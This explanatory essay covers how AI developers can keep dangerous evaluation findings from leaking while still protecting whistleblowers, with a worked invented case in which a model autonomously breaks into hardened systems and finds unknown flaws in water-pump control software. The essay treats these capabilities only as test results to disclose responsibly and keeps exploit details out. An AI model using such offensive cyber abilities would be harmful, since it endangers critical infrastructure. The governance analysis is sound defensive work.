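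Some people disclose a finding because they think their employer is hiding a danger. The logs and marked copies that would catch someone like Christopher Hill, who passed Australian statistics to a trader, would also identify these whistleblowers.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. On October 1, 2026, the company confirmed that it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026).

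The researchers give a different account in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak was the technical contact for METR, one of the two groups that OpenAI had invited to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. He wrote that OpenAI told him only verbally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, and did not specify what he had said or when. Balesni said he was accused of talking too much to outside safety organisations, but that he had never shared the company's intellectual property. In a letter to OpenAI quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers added that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

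Wang's case was about her access to an executive's email inbox. She said she had once needed that access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it. If that is accurate, OpenAI failed in its responsibility to keep its access list up to date.

OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It has not published the details and METR declined to comment, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. The researchers say the firings have discouraged colleagues from speaking openly. That could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds, because employees who don't know what the offence was can't tell what is still allowed.

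Ordinary US whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but many dangers from AI are not yet illegal, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million in equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which backed down after press coverage. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to broaden the protections it is considering. In California, late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of workers it protects, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

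A developer can distinguish reporting a danger from leaking more clearly in its own policy by asking who received the information, how much they received, and whether the person who disclosed it stood to gain. An employee who tells a regulator that the company has buried a failed test is reporting a danger, while one who tells a friend with a trading account is leaking, even if the test result is equally alarming. Giving a journalist the main result is harder to classify, particularly if the employee tried the official channels first without success. It is much harder to defend giving the journalist a working attack, because a regulator or the software's maker could act on it without the same risk.

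The policy should name the outside bodies that staff may approach without permission and state that no confidentiality agreement overrides this. For staff who work with evaluators, it should list what they may share and provide a place to record what they shared. A written list would have helped both sides in Korbak's case.

When a finding leaks, someone independent of the company should first decide whether the person who disclosed it seems to have been warning a body on that list about a danger. If so, investigators should fix any security problem without using the logs or marked copies to identify that person.

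## One model's findings, from first test to publication

This case is invented. In January, before anyone has tested a new model, its developer announces that it will publish its next list of evaluations on March 31. In March, the developer and a government safety institute test the model and find that it can break into well-defended systems without human help, which puts it over the developer's highest threshold for cyber risk. During the tests, the model also finds two previously unknown flaws in software that controls water pumps.

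One employee, the release officer, approves every name on the access list and has a deputy for nights and weekends. Until March 29, only 25 people know that the model has crossed the threshold: 12 of the developer's testers and engineers, 6 people at the institute, 3 at an outside evaluator, and 4 who make decisions or keep records.

### The timetable

| Date | Who learns what | Who decides | What goes on record |
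|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 (30 days before) | Nobody has a result yet; testing starts | The developer and the institute agree on the tests and the threshold | The test plan, the access list and signed trading bans |
| March 11 (20 days before) | The 25 learn that the model has crossed the threshold | The developer's safety group and the institute, separately | Two dated judgements and a hash of each |
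| March 12 (19 days before) | The maintainers of the pump software learn about the flaws, but not about the model | The developer's head of security | The report, the reply and the expected patch date |
| March 17 (14 days before) | A government team that protects water systems learns which software needs attention | The release officer, once the team has said what it will do | The team's answer and the exact text it received |
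| March 26 (5 days before) | Nobody new; the institute and the evaluator return their last corrections to the card | The release officer; an independent reviewer settles disputes about hazards | Each change and the reason for it |
| March 29 (2 days before) | 60 more people learn the headline result | The release officer, name by name | The names, and when each person heard |
| March 31 (release) | Everyone gets the headline result at 9 a.m. and the card at noon | Two people approve each release | Server logs and checks from outside the network |
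| April 14 (14 days after) | Everyone learns the details of the pump flaws, a week after the patch | The developer and the maintainers | The patch date and the public advisory |
| April 30 (30 days after) | Everyone learns which outsiders had early access; the auditor gets the full file | The auditor | Total exposure and every departure from the plan |

The developer and the institute write their judgements on March 11 without seeing each other's, and the card includes both if they disagree. The US government's process has no such check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

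The test records need enough detail for an outsider to judge the result. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* recommends that an assessment disclose the system tested, its tools, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available, and the checks on the results. Testers often adjust their prompts as they go. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national safety institutes, advises them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect. Such a record would also show whether a developer had dropped a successful prompt to get a milder score.

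The 60 people who join on March 29 include web staff, press officers, the officials who will advise water companies, and safety researchers from the developer's other teams. The researchers have two days to object if the card understates the finding. Reporters and independent experts read the card on paper between 9 a.m. and noon on March 31, when the headline is already public.

The card can describe the tests without helping an attacker. For biology, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends that public reports name the general field and the type of test, such as an automated benchmark or a controlled trial. A card on hacking could likewise state that the model attacked hardened industrial networks, but leave out the product names.

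### Two plans compared

Many companies would find it easier to tell everyone working on the launch at the start. The table compares that approach with the plan above, and with versions that change only the number of people or only the number of days. It uses the earlier exposure formula and made-up leak rate of 1 in 50,000 per person-day.

| Who knows, and for how long | Person-days | Chance of a leak |
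|---|---|---|
| 200 people for 30 days | 6,000 | 11% |
| 200 people for 20 days | 4,000 | 7.7% |
| 25 people for 30 days | 750 | 1.5% |
| 25 people for 20 days, and 60 more for the last 2 days | 620 | 1.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from telling fewer people. The 60 people told late make up most of those who know by the end, but they add only 120 person-days. If the true leak rate were ten times higher, the first, careless plan would have a 70% chance of a leak. The last, careful plan would have about a 12% chance, which is close to the careless plan's risk at the current estimate.

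The figure of 620 person-days is probably too low. If eight testers could see from March 1 where the results were heading, and ten maintainers and officials guessed on March 12 that an AI model had found the pump flaws, the total would rise by 270 person-days and the chance of a leak would rise to 1.8%. That is still less than a sixth of the risk under the first plan.

A much bigger problem is that employees may already be using the model. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before its announcement. If 200 employees used a model for that long and all of them recognised what it could do, they would accumulate 8,400 person-days, which means a 15% chance of a leak that the access list would do nothing to reduce. The plan therefore works only if the developer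 also restricts access to the model until March 31.

### How the plan fits existing rules

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers some of the same steps, including the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and a system card at launch, but it doesn't specify how long each step should take or who may know the result in the meantime. To protect an unreleased model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), it requires detailed logs and approval from several people, but it lists no such controls for test results.

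The outside evaluator in the invented case may publish its own headline result after March 31, even if the model never launches. OpenAI's standard terms appear to be stricter. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes sample contract clauses that require evaluators to get written approval before publishing. The clauses treat anything learned from a model as confidential if the model isn't publicly available, so an evaluator would need permission to publish a result about a shelved one. Another clause ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI has approved reports by several evaluators, including METR and Irregular, but all the examples it gives concern models it released.

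A developer that takes part in the US government's voluntary scheme may need more than 30 days, because government testers can have the model for that long before "trusted partners" receive it. The delay also involves more people, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. The developer could shorten the wait by publishing the headline result on the day the partners get access.

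If the institute is foreign, a US developer also needs to know whether it may share the model at all. The White House dropped its objection to early British testing in October 2026, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed sharing with foreign governments as a question the unpublished framework left open. The developer should get a written answer before March 1.

### Which lockup features to keep

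| Feature of crop and jobs reports | For AI findings | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed release time | Usable unchanged | A developer can publish a headline result at a set minute even if some details have to wait for a patch |
| Sealed room | Unsuitable | Testing takes weeks, and nobody can lock testers in for that long |
| Late calculation of the result | Usable with changes | The final judgement can wait, but people watching a hacking test see what the model does |
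| Officials must enter the lockup and stay until release | Usable with changes | It suits officials who only want to prepare a comment, but those with systems to patch need notice and have to be free to act |
| Press access before release | Usable with changes | A long card takes hours to understand, but reporters should read it on paper after the headline is out |
| Release calendar | Usable with changes | A developer can't schedule discoveries, but it can schedule the dates on which it lists its tests |
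| Criminal penalties for early disclosure | Usable with changes | The 1909 law covers only crop information, so a developer has to rely on contracts, trading bans and general laws |

### A government asks for an indefinite delay

Suppose that on March 30 an official calls the developer's chief executive and asks the company to withhold the finding for national security reasons. The official gives no end date. All 85 people on the list already know the headline result.

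The release officer first asks the official to put the request in writing and to say which part of the finding is dangerous, who is using the time to reduce the danger, and when they will finish. If the official refuses, the officer writes down what was said and emails the official a copy. The developer's record may be the only one the public ever sees. Anthropic announced the US government's June 2026 order to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, but the government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

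The developer also has to find out whether this is a request or an order. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) concludes that the June executive order on AI testing gives the government no veto over launches. But the government has other powers, and it used export controls against Anthropic ten days after the president signed the order. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which is highly critical of the administration, argues that this made later requests hard to refuse. On June 26 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group, saying in its announcement that the government had requested this. The administration approved a broad launch by July 8.

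That episode is a useful precedent because OpenAI disclosed the request on the day it complied, and the restriction ended within two weeks. But the request was about access to a model, not publication of a finding. In the invented case, the developer can agree to postpone the model's release and still publish the headline result on March 31.

If the official is worried about the water pumps, the plan already keeps the pumps' flaws private until there is a patch. If the official objects to the headline, the developer can offer a short delay, say to April 14, and announce on March 31 that a result exists and when it will come out. The developer should accept a longer delay only under a legal order. In that case, it would publish whatever notice the order allowed and leave a sealed copy of the finding with independent custodians.

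An indefinite delay might not keep the finding secret. With 85 people knowing about it, the chance of a leak at the assumed rate rises from 1.2% to about 6% after one extra month and 27% after six. After 14 months, a leak is more likely than not. The real rate could be higher, because some of the 85 may come to believe the company is hiding a danger.

If a government allows exceptions to a publication halt, it should publish the rule for them. The halt on CAISI's reports in June 2026 seems to have had some. Officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, but its parent agency, NIST, has since listed items about GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, Chinese models released on June 16 and August 14. Without a written rule, outsiders can't tell whether officials release reports on foreign models because those reports are safer to publish or because they are less embarrassing.

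### A draft appears six days early

In the second failure, a reporter emails the developer at 7:40 p.m. on March 25 with a link to a draft of the card. An employee had saved the draft in a web folder that they believed was private, but the folder's settings were wrong. The exposure formula doesn't capture this risk because it counts only people who might talk.

The release officer's deputy, who is on duty, follows the decision tree for leaks. By 7:50 the deputy has opened the link from a computer outside the company's network and confirmed that anyone can read the draft. Web staff block the folder and have the caching company delete its copies. The draft names the pump software but does not explain the flaws, because the developer kept those details in a separate file. The deputy calls the software's maintainers at 8:05, and that evening the government team advises water companies to disconnect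 the pumps from the internet.

At 8:30 the developer publishes the headline result on its website, marked as provisional. The deputy told the institute just beforehand but did not wait for its approval.

The draft also wrongly says that the model succeeded in 64% of its attacks. The testers have since found a faulty test and lowered the figure to 58%. The developer publishes the correction that night, because people will otherwise quote the higher number for days. It keeps March 31 as the date for the full card, because the institute and the evaluator still have a day to send corrections and there is little left in the card that anyone could trade on.

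The next morning, investigators save the server logs and ask the caching company for its logs. If the folder was open for long, they also ask the market regulator to look for unusual trades. The other 60 people do not need to join the access list.

### Evaluators without secure premises

Suppose the outside evaluator is a three-person nonprofit in a shared office. It can't afford guards or a sealed room, but it can avoid holding most of the dangerous material. Its staff can work remotely on the developer's computers and leave the transcripts there. Each of them needs a laptop used only for this work, with an encrypted disk and a second login step, and they should keep results out of email and chat. A spreadsheet is enough for the access list, and free software can calculate a hash.

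Running fewer tests also reduces exposure. According to a UK AISI summary, France's national institute advises evaluators with limited resources to start by asking which decision their results will inform. If that decision depends on whether the model can attack hardened systems, the nonprofit can skip the easy challenges. If three people then finish the tests in ten days, they add only 30 person-days of exposure.

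The nonprofit may have private test questions that it doesn't want the developer to keep. OpenAI says it offers evaluators "zero-data retention" where needed, meaning it doesn't store what they send to the model. A small evaluator can ask for the same, but must then keep its own record of the tests because the developer won't have one. It can leave an encrypted copy with the institute in case the laptops are lost or stolen.

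A small evaluator has little bargaining power over its contract, so it should focus on getting a date after which it may publish its headline result.

### What an auditor would check

The auditor should not depend on the developer for money. For the government's own tests, the Federation of American Scientists suggests federally funded research centers, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, because their agreements restrict outside work. A similar body could audit a developer.

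On April 30 the auditor first checks that the test plan, the threshold and the trading bans were all in place before the first test. The auditor also checks whether the developer changed the definition of its threshold during March. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its framework, with reasons, within 30 days. Under that rule, a developer that loosened a threshold on March 12 could wait until April 11 to disclose it, after the card had been published.

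Next, the auditor compares the access list with the logs for both the files and the model. The list has 85 names, few enough to check them all. Suppose nine employees who were not on the list opened the results on March 16. By March 31 they add 135 person-days, which raises the total to 755 but the chance of a leak to only 1.5%. Their access is still a clear breach because nobody approved it.

The auditor then checks the two judgements from March 11 against their hashes and compares them with the published card. The wording may have changed for good reasons, but the record should include an explanation for every change. The auditor looks especially closely at changes that followed a call from the government or from the team selling the model.

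A developer could alter its own records, so records held by others are better evidence. The institute has its own judgement, the maintainers know when they received the report about the pumps, and the caching company knows when the card first became available. If their accounts differ from the developer's file, the auditor should ask why before accepting either version.

A missing record should count as a failure to follow the plan. Otherwise, the developer could hide a breach by writing nothing down. A recorded exception is less serious, because over 60 days somebody will fall ill, a patch will be late, or an engineer will need access at short notice. If the file contains no exceptions, the auditor should suspect that someone filled it in afterwards.
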